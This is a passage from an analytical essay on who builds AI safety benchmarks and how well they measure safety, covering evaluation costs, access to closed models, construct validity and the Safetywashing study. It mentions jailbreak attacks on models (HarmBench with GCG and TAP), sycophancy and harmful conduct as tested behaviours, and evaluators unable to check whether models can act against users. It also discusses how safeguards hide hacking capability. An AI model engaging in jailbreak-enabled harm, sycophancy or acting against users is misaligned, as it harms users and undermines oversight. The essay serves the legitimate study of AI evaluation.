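where $B$ is the cost of building the test, $M$ is the number of models, $R$ is the number of times each model takes the test and $c$ is the cost of one pass.

For a multiple-choice test, $c$ is tiny. If WMDP's 3,668 questions average 200 tokens each, running the test once at $15 per million tokens (the price of Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model) costs about $11. Testing ten models would cost about $110, so almost all the money is spent on writing the questions.

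Agent tests are different because an agent works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and trying again when something fails, and the tester pays for every step. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, collects the costs of many such tests. Some of its figures are below, with the original HELM for comparison.

| Test | One evaluation | Cost |
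|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One commercial model, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to reproduce | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

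These tests mostly measure ability, but a safety test that has an agent work for hours would cost a similar amount. On PaperBench, comparing six models with three runs each would cost $171,000, nearly as much as all of WMDP's questions cost, and researchers would have to pay most of that again when the next models came out.

Agents need to be tested repeatedly because their results vary between runs. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when an agent has to succeed in all eight attempts. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about four minutes, but it could be a university group's whole budget for a project.

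Many researchers therefore run each test once. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a study of hallucinations in scientific agents, put 1,295 queries to ten models and gave no error bars because of the "prohibitive computational cost". The evaluation had cost about $350, so five runs would have cost about $1,750. That may have been too much for the team, and time may also have been short. Larger budgets are also strained. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and one pass over a version with images can cost $2,200 or more. A team developing an agent might need dozens of passes.

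Researchers have found ways to make tests cheaper to run, but these methods work much better on question sets than on agent tests. They could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still produce nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the largest reduction that preserves the ranking is about a factor of 2 to 3.5, and no general method exists for tests in which the agent has to train a model.

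Even on question sets, using fewer questions is less useful for safety than it looks. A smaller test that keeps the ranking of models is enough for a leaderboard, but a safety team also wants to find rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 200, a test of 100 randomly chosen requests has a 61 percent chance of finding no failures.

Sharing results would help more. A company, a university and an auditor often pay separately to run the same test on the same model, and publish only a percentage score. *Messier* (2026) describes agent evaluations that cost about $10,000 and releases the detailed results so that others don't have to rerun the evaluations. It also warns that rising costs widen the gap between rich and poor research groups.

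Agent testing has therefore ended universities' cost advantage in large, repeated comparisons of frontier models, though they can still afford to design the tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes how private firms with the capital to test many models, such as Artificial Analysis, now make such comparisons. A university could also publish an agent test and leave AI developers to run it at their own expense. But each developer would then choose the settings and decide whether to publish its score, so the university would no longer be an independent tester.

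### Expertise that companies can also buy

A test of whether a model could help someone grow a virus needs virologists, and a test of biased hiring advice needs people who know employment law. A university may have both on one campus, along with speakers of languages and specialists in subjects that few AI companies would hire for. Its doctoral students can also spend a year on a set of test items without charging consultants' rates.

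Psychology and education departments also know a lot about measurement. Item response theory, for example, comes from school and aptitude testing. It estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The tinyBenchmarks paper used it to choose 100 questions that could stand in for the 14,000 in MMLU, the general knowledge test, with an error of about 2 percent.

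AI safety could use more of this knowledge. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier paper in which Chouldechova and colleagues found that comparisons of attack success rates often involve unlike measurements.

However, companies can now hire the same people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June 2026 models describes a trial in which seven chemists with PhDs worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help and three worked with only the internet. In another, five teams each combined a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. Outside specialists graded the results. In both trials, participants with access to the model used a version with its safeguards removed, which a university could not have offered them. With Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic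 also compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry also rose from 21 percent in 2004 to about 70 percent in 2020, according to a 2023 study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson.

Models may take over some of the writing as well, as they did for DRBench Pro. This is less likely for the most dangerous subjects, because the public versions of leading models now block many requests about biology and hacking. They would probably block a professor's request for 500 questions on enhancing viruses. Companies can use their own unrestricted models, so this work is also easier for them.

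The remaining advantage of universities is their breadth of expertise and freedom to choose subjects. A company hires experts for the risks it has decided to measure, usually catastrophic ones or those that could embarrass it. A linguist at a university can test how models treat speakers of a minority dialect without first persuading a product team that the question matters.

### Careers that reward new benchmarks

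NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Researchers whose main product is a test can publish it there as a standalone paper, which counts towards a doctorate, a job or a promotion. Vishwarupe and colleagues say three other major conferences (ICML, ICLR and ACL) later followed NeurIPS's example.

A popular benchmark also brings in citations for years, because everyone who uses it is supposed to cite it. This can happen without peer review; the AdvBench paper is heavily cited but still a preprint. Solanke counted 46 safety benchmarks that had appeared only as preprints, or 36 percent of those with a known place of publication.

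Academics get much less credit for maintaining a benchmark than for creating one. Maintenance includes correcting the answer key, replacing items that have leaked into training data, and keeping the code running when companies withdraw old models. This work doesn't normally lead to a new paper, and the student who wrote the code has often graduated by the time it breaks. TruthfulQA did get a repaired multiple-choice version from its original team, but more than three years after its release.

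Solanke's April 2026 catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks classifies 137 of the code repositories (70 percent) and 96 of the datasets on Hugging Face (49 percent) as stale. Solanke concludes that the field has plenty of benchmarks but lacks agreed standards for maintaining them, and recommends treating maintenance as part of a benchmark's quality.

The figures are less damning than they seem. The paper does not define "stale", and a repository can go untouched for two years because nothing is wrong with it. A fixed set of questions is supposed to stay the same, because changes make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Many of the benchmarks are also old, as more appeared in 2023 than in any other year. The true share for datasets could be higher than 49 percent, because some of the 195 benchmarks may never have had a dataset on Hugging Face.

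The catalogue does not separate companies' benchmarks from academic ones, so it can't show that universities are worse at upkeep. Companies have permanent engineers who could do the upkeep, but they also drop projects that no longer interest them and have little reason to maintain a public test on which their own models do badly.

The best-run academic projects have struggled with upkeep too. HELM stopped taking new evaluations in June 2026 despite having a dedicated centre at Stanford behind it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led from Princeton, has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Its team removed one of its set-ups for τ-bench in December 2025 after finding that it leaked information to the agents. The team also reported that an agent that did nothing would pass 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks as originally written. Such upkeep matters to anyone who relied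 on those scores, but researchers get far less credit for a correction than for a new leaderboard.

The academic system is good at producing the first version of a test but worse at updating it. This is a serious weakness in safety testing, because developers can train against a public test as soon as it appears, so the first version may be useful for only a year or two.

### How independent academics are

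A frontier lab that tests its own model before release has a lot of money at stake in the result, while a professor with no shares in the company has no product to delay. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators lack the developer's clear conflict of interest, and that a developer cannot choose which of the evaluators' runs to publish.

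Many academics do have ties to the companies, though, and joint authorship is the easiest to observe. Nearly a third of the open safety datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review had authors from both universities and companies. A company co-author gives the company a say in a test that will rank its own models against its rivals'. Their involvement does not make the test biased, and they may be the only person on the team who knows how people really misuse the product.

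Funding is harder to trace, since a company might pay for a laboratory, a fellowship or a conference without having any part in a particular paper.

Free model credits could affect results even if nobody intends it. Suppose a research group has $10,000 to run PaperBench, enough for one pass by one agent. Company A then offers $76,000 in credits for its own model. The group can now test A's model eight times and a rival's once, so its estimate of A's score will be fairly precise, while its estimate of the rival's will be very uncertain. If the rival's agent has an unlucky run, the published table will make A look better. The group also knows that A might not renew the credits after an embarrassing paper.

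Jobs create a similar tie, because many AI graduates go to companies and a student who builds a test may soon apply to a developer whose models it covers. This could make the student less critical of those models, although cleverly demonstrating a model's failures is also a good way to get hired.

Academics also have a stake in the results, because a benchmark that leading models fail makes a more interesting paper than one they pass. TruthfulQA openly reports selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong, but a less careful team could use the same method to make almost any model look bad. The attack on GPT-4 that Souly and colleagues could not reproduce suggests that researchers outside AI companies can exaggerate too.

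Independence from companies therefore removes one motive for distorting a result, but not others. But a lab that has to choose between delaying a release and explaining away a bad score is under much more pressure than a professor who wants a better paper. The ideal evidence would be a comparison of how each company's models rank on tests from teams with and without ties to that company. The large reviews of benchmark authorship didn't record funding or credits, so their data can't be used to make this comparison.

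### Access to the models

Anyone with a credit card can test a public chatbot for bias or see whether it refuses a harmful request. What else an outsider can learn depends on the kind of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
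| White-box | Examine all the internal workings and retrain the model |

A black-box tester who gets no dangerous answer cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. With white-box access, the tester could retrain the model to stop refusing and then ask again.

Universities already have white-box access to models whose weights are public, and WMDP relied on such access to test unlearning. Stanford HAI reports that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after access only through the developer's interface, which accounted for 45 of the 95 models. Most academics have black-box access to those 45 models after release and no access before it. Charnock and colleagues point out that when testers in this position evaluate dangerous abilities, the public safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and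 limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a reliable estimate.

Terms of use are another obstacle. HarmBench bases its harmful behaviours on companies' usage policies, so anyone who runs it on a commercial model sends hundreds of requests that the developer forbids. A company that applied its policy literally could close the account halfway through the test. Anthropic's terms also ban the use of Claude to develop competing models, and since June 2026 its software has detected and diverted some requests about training frontier language models. The company expects this not to affect the great majority of AI research.

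The biggest change for outside testers in 2026 was the release of one model in two versions. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic said at the launch that both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about hacking or certain kinds of biology, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

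An outsider who tests Fable 5's hacking skills is therefore mostly testing Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish separate hacking scores for Fable 5 because its safeguards intervened so consistently that the scores would have nearly matched those of Opus 4.8. The company's scores for the other two models show how much hacking ability such a test could miss.

| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
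|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working attack on part of the browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Steps completed towards an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model found a flaw and could use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

An outsider who measured 78 percent on CyberGym would be only slightly wrong about the underlying model. On the Firefox test, the same outsider might report that the model almost never succeeds, even though it succeeds nearly nine times out of ten without safeguards.

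The result also depends on a technical setting. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the older model automatically and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a blocked request by default, and have to switch the fallback on. Let $s_M$ be the underlying model's score, $s_O$ the older model's score and $q$ the share of items that the safeguards flag. If flagged items are as hard as the others, the tester will measure

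$$\text{fallback on: }(1-q)s_M+q\,s_O\qquad\text{fallback off: }(1-q)s_M$$

Suppose the underlying model scores 80 percent, the older fallback model scores 40 percent, and the safeguards flag 90 percent of items. A tester would measure 44 percent with the fallback on, but only 8 percent with it off and blocked requests counted as failures. Two university teams could each publish one of these numbers in good faith as Fable 5's hacking score.

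Real runs are more complicated than this because the safeguards can trigger partway through a task. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model could have done some of the early work.

Testing the public version is still useful because it measures what an ordinary user can get, and a university that got past the safeguards would have found something important. But such a test no longer measures how dangerous the underlying model is, which matters if a vetted user misuses the unrestricted version or someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a very capable and determined state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biological abilities.

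The two-version arrangement has continued. Anthropic's page on the version current in November 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says vetted life scientists and security teams can apply for access through verification programmes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

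Some university researchers should qualify for these programmes. But the programmes are for people who want to use the model to defend networks or study biology, and may be less suited to a researcher who wants to publish how well it carries out attacks. The company also decides who gets access, even when the purpose is to check its own claims. Governments can interrupt access too. US export controls did so for Mythos 5 for a time, and Anthropic then restored access for a set of American organisations, which would not have helped a laboratory in Oxford or Milan.

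Specialist evaluators have received the deepest access, but even they have had trouble getting it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers the same level of access, but Huo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive. In December Apollo Research, a participant in the pilot, said that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

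Government status does not guarantee access either. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested early versions of Mythos 5, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute might not get the two companies' next models. Evaluators who do get access may have very little time. The institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

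Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way for academics to check claims about closed models without publishing anything dangerous. A company that wanted to publish a safety claim at NeurIPS would either release the test materials or show them to a confidential panel. If it did neither, it could not use the claim to argue that a model is safe to release. The rule would cover only conference papers, so a company could avoid it by putting the claim in a system card.

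Academics can therefore get access to the models they need to test for bias, refusals and false beliefs, and to run almost any test on an open model. Most of them lack the access needed to test the leading closed models for dangerous abilities.

### Advantage or necessity

The rival explanation is that universities build tests because they can't train frontier models. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, plus five from collaborations between the two. A professor who wants to work on the most capable systems but can't build one can still write test questions for them.

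The two explanations overlap. Suppose 100 researchers at a university could produce either ten good tests or a tenth of a frontier model in a year, while 100 at a company could produce either 20 tests or two models. The company is better at both, but it gives up a tenth of a model for each test it makes, while the university gives up only a hundredth. The university therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in tests. In this weak sense, being unable to train models is itself a reason why evaluation suits universities. The five premises are meant to support the stronger claim that universities would be good at making tests even if they had other options.

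Suppose a donor gives a university as much computing power as a frontier lab has, worth tens of billions of dollars a year, with no conditions. If its benchmark designers all started training models, that would suggest they had been making tests mainly because they lacked the computing power to train models. If most of them kept making tests and used the new computers to run each agent test 50 times, the work must have had other attractions.

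To build a frontier model, the university in this experiment would need research staff as well as computers. Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. If the university succeeded, it would have its own model to defend and would lose some of its independence. The researchers' choice would also reflect their preferences rather than their abilities. A chemist might give up writing tests because she finds training models more exciting, even if her tests had been better than any company's.

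ImageNet is some evidence that academics do not build benchmarks only because they cannot afford to train leading models. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton released this image recognition dataset, which became the basis of the most influential benchmark of its time. Universities could still train leading models then, and in 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with one. The more recent growth in safety benchmarks is harder to interpret. It came as frontier training moved beyond universities' reach, which is consistent with necessity, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave everyone more to test.

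Better evidence would come from smaller, real cases that resemble the thought experiment. When a national computing centre awards large allocations, researchers could compare groups that narrowly won with groups that narrowly missed, and see whether the winners made fewer benchmarks afterwards. They could also follow benchmark designers who move to frontier labs. If most stop making tests once they have the chance to train models, that would support the view that academics make benchmarks out of necessity.

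Neither study would show whether academic tests are any good. To find out, reviewers could take academic and company tests of the same risk, remove the names, check each for wrong answers and construct validity, and assess how long it remained useful. Companies would have to include some of their private tests, since the ones they publish may not be typical. If the academic tests were no better, universities could still claim to be cheaper, more independent or more willing to publish, but not to be better at designing evaluations.

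## How well the benchmarks measure safety

A perfect safety benchmark would let people predict from a model's score how much harm the model will cause in use. Existing benchmarks fall well short of this, and a high score on some of them mostly shows that a model is capable.

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, is easier to judge in parts. The invented benchmark of 200 requests for deceptive notes needs a clear definition of help with deception, including whether a joke note about piano keys counts. It also needs a representative sample of requests. If all 200 were for notes to employers, the benchmark would miss fake reviews, forged references and romance scams. Even with a clear definition and a fair sample, halving a model's failure rate might not halve the deception that results, because the most determined liars may rephrase their requests.

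Two reviews have looked for problems like these. Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds, and Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks in a review from January 2026.

For the safety review, Yu and colleagues searched leading conferences and a preprint server for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". They read the papers in batches and recorded how each test worked. After 160 benchmarks they had stopped finding new patterns, and they continued to 210 to be sure. This stopping rule comes from qualitative research, where the aim is to find every theme. It is less suited to estimating percentages, because a sample can include every kind of fault and still have the wrong share of each. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. The sample is also broad, covering tests of driving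 software and face recognition as well as chatbots.

### Definitions of harm

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers and found that 78 percent define the property they test. In nearly half of these cases, researchers disagree about what the term means, and "harmlessness" is a typical example.

The 78 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed on whether it contained a definition only 54 percent of the time. They would have agreed about 66 percent of the time if each had answered yes at random for 78 percent of papers. The difference between defining "harmlessness" and merely describing it seems to be a matter of opinion.

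Only 79 of the 210 safety benchmarks (38 percent) base their definitions or measures on something outside the paper, such as a regulation or an established framework. For the rest, the creators decide what is harmful, and other people may disagree. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated the same chatbot answers as less toxic than women did. A benchmark that keeps only the majority's label does not show such differences.

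AIR 2024 is an example of a benchmark with a well-grounded definition. Its risk categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71 percent of AIR 2024's third-level categories. Yet when Yu and colleagues applied their 37-item checklist to AIR 2024, it fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. One of the missing items was a margin of error for its refusal rates. The checklist is demanding, and some items, such as involving the communities that a harm affects, would take far more work than others, but adding a margin of error takes almost no work.

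### What the items cover

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by how well people know and understand the risks each one tests. The category names come from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks that testers already look for | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that researchers expect but do not yet understand well | 33 |
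| Unknown knowns | Problems familiar in other fields that safety testers overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

The first group includes fixed lists of jailbreak prompts, and the second includes programs that keep generating new ones. The third includes CARNOVEL, which tests driving software in situations unlike those in its training data. One of the two benchmarks in the last group, LLMArena, has several models interact, which can bring out behaviour, such as herding, that no model shows alone.

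The 170 benchmarks of known risks make up 81 percent of the total. This imbalance is partly unavoidable, since someone has to know about a risk before writing questions on it. It is a good reason to use red-teaming and monitoring as well, but a weaker reason to criticize the benchmarks. A more avoidable fault is that only 72 of the 210 papers (34 percent) state which risks their test leaves out. Without that statement, readers can easily mistake a good score on English jailbreak prompts for general safety.

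Many benchmarks also do not test conversations. In 143 of the 210 (68 percent), the model receives one message and gives one answer. A teenager in distress may first mention a bad week at school and bring up self-harm only ten messages later. A test with one message per item cannot show whether the model detects the risk in such a conversation.

The wider review found similar gaps in how researchers choose items. About 12 percent of the 445 benchmarks used only material that was easy to get, and 7 percent used only random samples. Convenient material can have hidden quirks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score may not predict how well it handles harder numbers.

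Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers judged 119 to be realistic in themselves, but only 23 papers (about 5 percent) compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. Such a comparison is the most direct evidence of validity a paper can offer. The exact numbers are again doubtful, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed on how realistic its tasks were only 32 percent of the time. But even if the reviewers missed half of the comparisons, nine papers in ten would lack one.

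### Pass rates without severity

Suppose two models each give five harmful answers to 100 requests. One writes five rude limericks about a colleague, and the other gives working instructions for five explosives. Both score 95 percent on a pass-or-fail test, because it doesn't measure how harmful each answer is.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 base their levels on the judgement of their creators or a language model, or give no reason for them. Yu and colleagues cite StrongREJECT as a benchmark whose creators used their own judgement.

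A scale is hard to interpret without a basis for comparing its levels. Averaging the levels makes sense if an answer at harm level 4 is twice as bad as one at level 2, but the average is close to meaningless if level 4 means deaths and level 2 means hurt feelings. Continuous scores have the same problem. A model's toxicity score might fall from 0.48 to 0.23, but nobody has shown that its users then encounter half as much harm.

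Small samples add uncertainty. A model that fails five of 100 randomly chosen requests could plausibly have a true failure rate from 2 to 11 percent. Yu and colleagues found that 198 of the 210 papers (94 percent) mention uncertainty in some form, usually in a disclaimer. Bean and colleagues found error estimates or statistical tests in 16 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed.

### From a refusal rate to exposure

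A benchmark usually tests each kind of harmful request about equally often, while real users ask for some kinds much more than others. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

$$\text{exposure frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{real-world prevalence}$$

A benchmark provides the refusal rate for a category of harmful requests, and the prevalence is the share of real requests that belong to that category. Multiplying the prevalence by the share of benchmark requests the model does not refuse estimates how often, out of all requests, someone asks for that kind of harmful content and gets it.

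The paper applies the formula to four categories of harm, but its printed results for violence and sexual content are wrong. The August 2026 version still contains the error. The table of results lists a refusal rate of 0.806 for violence and 0.848 for sexual content, while a chart in the appendix shows the same two rates the other way round. The formula gives these results with each set of rates (the prevalences are rounded):

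| Category | Prevalence | Exposure with the table's rates | Exposure with the chart's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.78% | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 5.9% | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

The refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content seem to be swapped in the table. If so, the chart is right, and the intended values are 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content. The table would then lead readers to think violence was the more common exposure, when sexual content is nearly ten times as common.

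The mistake does not weaken the argument behind the formula. The two refusal rates are only about four percentage points apart, but the exposures differ by a factor of six with one set of rates and almost ten with the other. Comparing only the refusal rates would miss this difference.

The formula counts every answer other than a refusal as harmful, which would include the piano-key note. It also relies on real users phrasing their requests much as the benchmark does. The biggest problem is that it leaves out severity. If one request in ten million concerns a biological weapon and the model refuses 90 percent of them, the exposure frequency is only 0.00000001, but a service with a billion requests a day would answer ten such requests daily.

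Yu and colleagues therefore also try adding the cost of the harm, using copyright as an example because courts put a price on it. They multiply five factors:

- GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6 percent failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests with human-written jailbreaks
- the roughly 1 percent of real requests that resemble jailbreaks
- a 0.2 percent chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit
- 3.65 million requests a year, from a service with 1,000 daily users
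- a typical court award of $31,591

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the order of $10,000.

This calculation is an illustration, and most of its inputs are rough. The 1 percent covers jailbreaks of every kind, few of which concern copyright, so it probably makes the estimate too high. The $31,591 award pushes the estimate down because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the middle of the range. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull up. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution (a common shape for sums of money) with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher. The calculation is still useful because it shows which numbers a safety team would need to find.

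The August 2026 version adds a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. It estimates that conversations about suicide attempts produce 14 times as much potential harm in total on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time, and the difference comes from popularity. According to the paper, 59 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT and 3 percent use Claude, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The estimated harm per conversation was therefore around 30 percent lower on OpenAI's model. Exposure-weighted scores are useful to a regulator who wants to know where most of the harm occurs, but a parent choosing between two chatbots needs the estimated harm per conversation.

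### The Safetywashing study

A benchmark can have a clear definition and well-chosen items and still mostly reward general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing* by comparing models' safety scores with their general capability. The title refers to presenting a capability gain as progress on safety, whether deliberately or not. For example, a company might train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model is safer.

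The researchers used 12 capability tests, including MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics, to give each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They calculated the score in three steps.

1. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that a test with widely scattered scores would not dominate.
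3. They combined the 12 rescaled results into a weighted sum, using a method called principal component analysis to find the weights.

In symbols, the score of model $i$ is

$$C_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the test's weight. Principal component analysis picks the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This one number captured about 71 percent of all the variation among the chat models on the 12 tests. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama 2 7B scored −1.86 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

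The team then ran the same models on safety tests, with every score arranged so that higher meant safer. For each test, they calculated the Spearman correlation with capability, which compares only the order of the models:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a safety test ranks five models in the same order as the capability score, except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is $1-12/120$, or 0.9. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

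For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
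| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Picks the right person | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resists the attacks | −0.28 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Avoids a biased guess | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with TAP attacks | Resists the attacks | −0.43 |
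| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the tests in the study correlated closely with capability. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute, slightly higher than their correlation with capability. With only 26 models, a correlation between about -0.39 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance, so the results for Discrim-Eval, GCG and the second set of BBQ questions are consistent with no relationship.

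The study reversed WMDP's score because the knowledge it tests is dangerous, which is why its large number is negative. More capable models answer more of its questions correctly, as they do on other knowledge tests, so WMDP depends on capability at least as much as TruthfulQA does. But a company cannot use it to present a bigger model as safer, because a bigger model normally gets a worse reversed score. A model far off the trend, such as one whose developer has removed the biology knowledge, would stand out.

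BBQ shows how a benchmark can be misused. Only one of its two parts, the questions that give too little information to answer, tests for bias. The other part is included as a comparison, and answering its questions correctly is largely a matter of reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on that part as a safety measure.

The choice of scoring rule alone can turn a safety test into a capability test. A common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) is the Brier score, which adds two things together:

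$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{(\text{accuracy}-\text{confidence})^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{accuracy})}_{\text{refinement}}$$

For a model that is always equally confident, the Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy times the error rate. Lower is better. Suppose model A is right 95 percent of the time but only 85 percent confident. Its score is $0.01+0.0475$, or about 0.06. Model B is right 70 percent of the time and exactly 70 percent confident, so its score is $0+0.21$. Model B is perfectly calibrated but scores much worse, because the second term falls as accuracy rises above 50 percent. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy among chat models, while a measure based on the calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

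Several of the researchers had also worked on HarmBench and WMDP, which did well in the study. But Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had also led the creation of ETHICS, which the study found to be one of the tests most closely tied to capability.

### When a safety property improves with capability

The obvious reply to the study is that a property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A medical school that tested its students on dangerous prescribing errors would probably find that the results followed their general exam grades, but it would still want to know which students were likely to harm a patient. Similarly, a chatbot that stops repeating false beliefs about heart attacks is safer for its users, even if the improvement came from making the model larger.

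Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that if a property will improve anyway as models become more capable, safety researchers can do more good by working on properties that won't. They also warn against treating the improvement as a fall in overall risk, because a larger model stores more information about pathogens as well as about heart attacks.

This advice depends on safety improving enough, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, fail 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of a safety test. The rank correlation between capability and safety is 1, yet the best model still fails half the time. When a failure is rare but disastrous, even a strong trend toward safety may leave too much risk.

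Another objection is that the correlation may come from how the models were developed rather than from the test. Newer models tend to be more capable, and developers have also given them more safety training. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' online summary of the study, and added that WMDP scores would also start to rise with capability if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and may not hold for later ones, and called them a practical starting point.

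The relationship between TruthfulQA scores and capability depends heavily on which models are tested. In 2021, larger models did worse on the benchmark. By 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores correlated with capability at 0.81 for chat models and 0.70 for base models. The questions were the same, so the change must have come from the models. According to the study's summary, sycophancy could change in the same way. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are a poor guide to how today's models would do on each test. The method is still useful, and a benchmark's creators can apply it with little extra work if they already have scores for a few dozen models.

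The summary also separates benchmarks that researchers try to improve on from "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The criticism applies only to the first kind, because a diagnostic test, such as one for hacking skill, is supposed to track capability.

### Academic authorship or benchmarking itself

Neither review shows whether academics are to blame for these faults. Yu and colleagues did not record who wrote each benchmark. Bean and colleagues did, but their paper does not compare the validity of academic and industry benchmarks.

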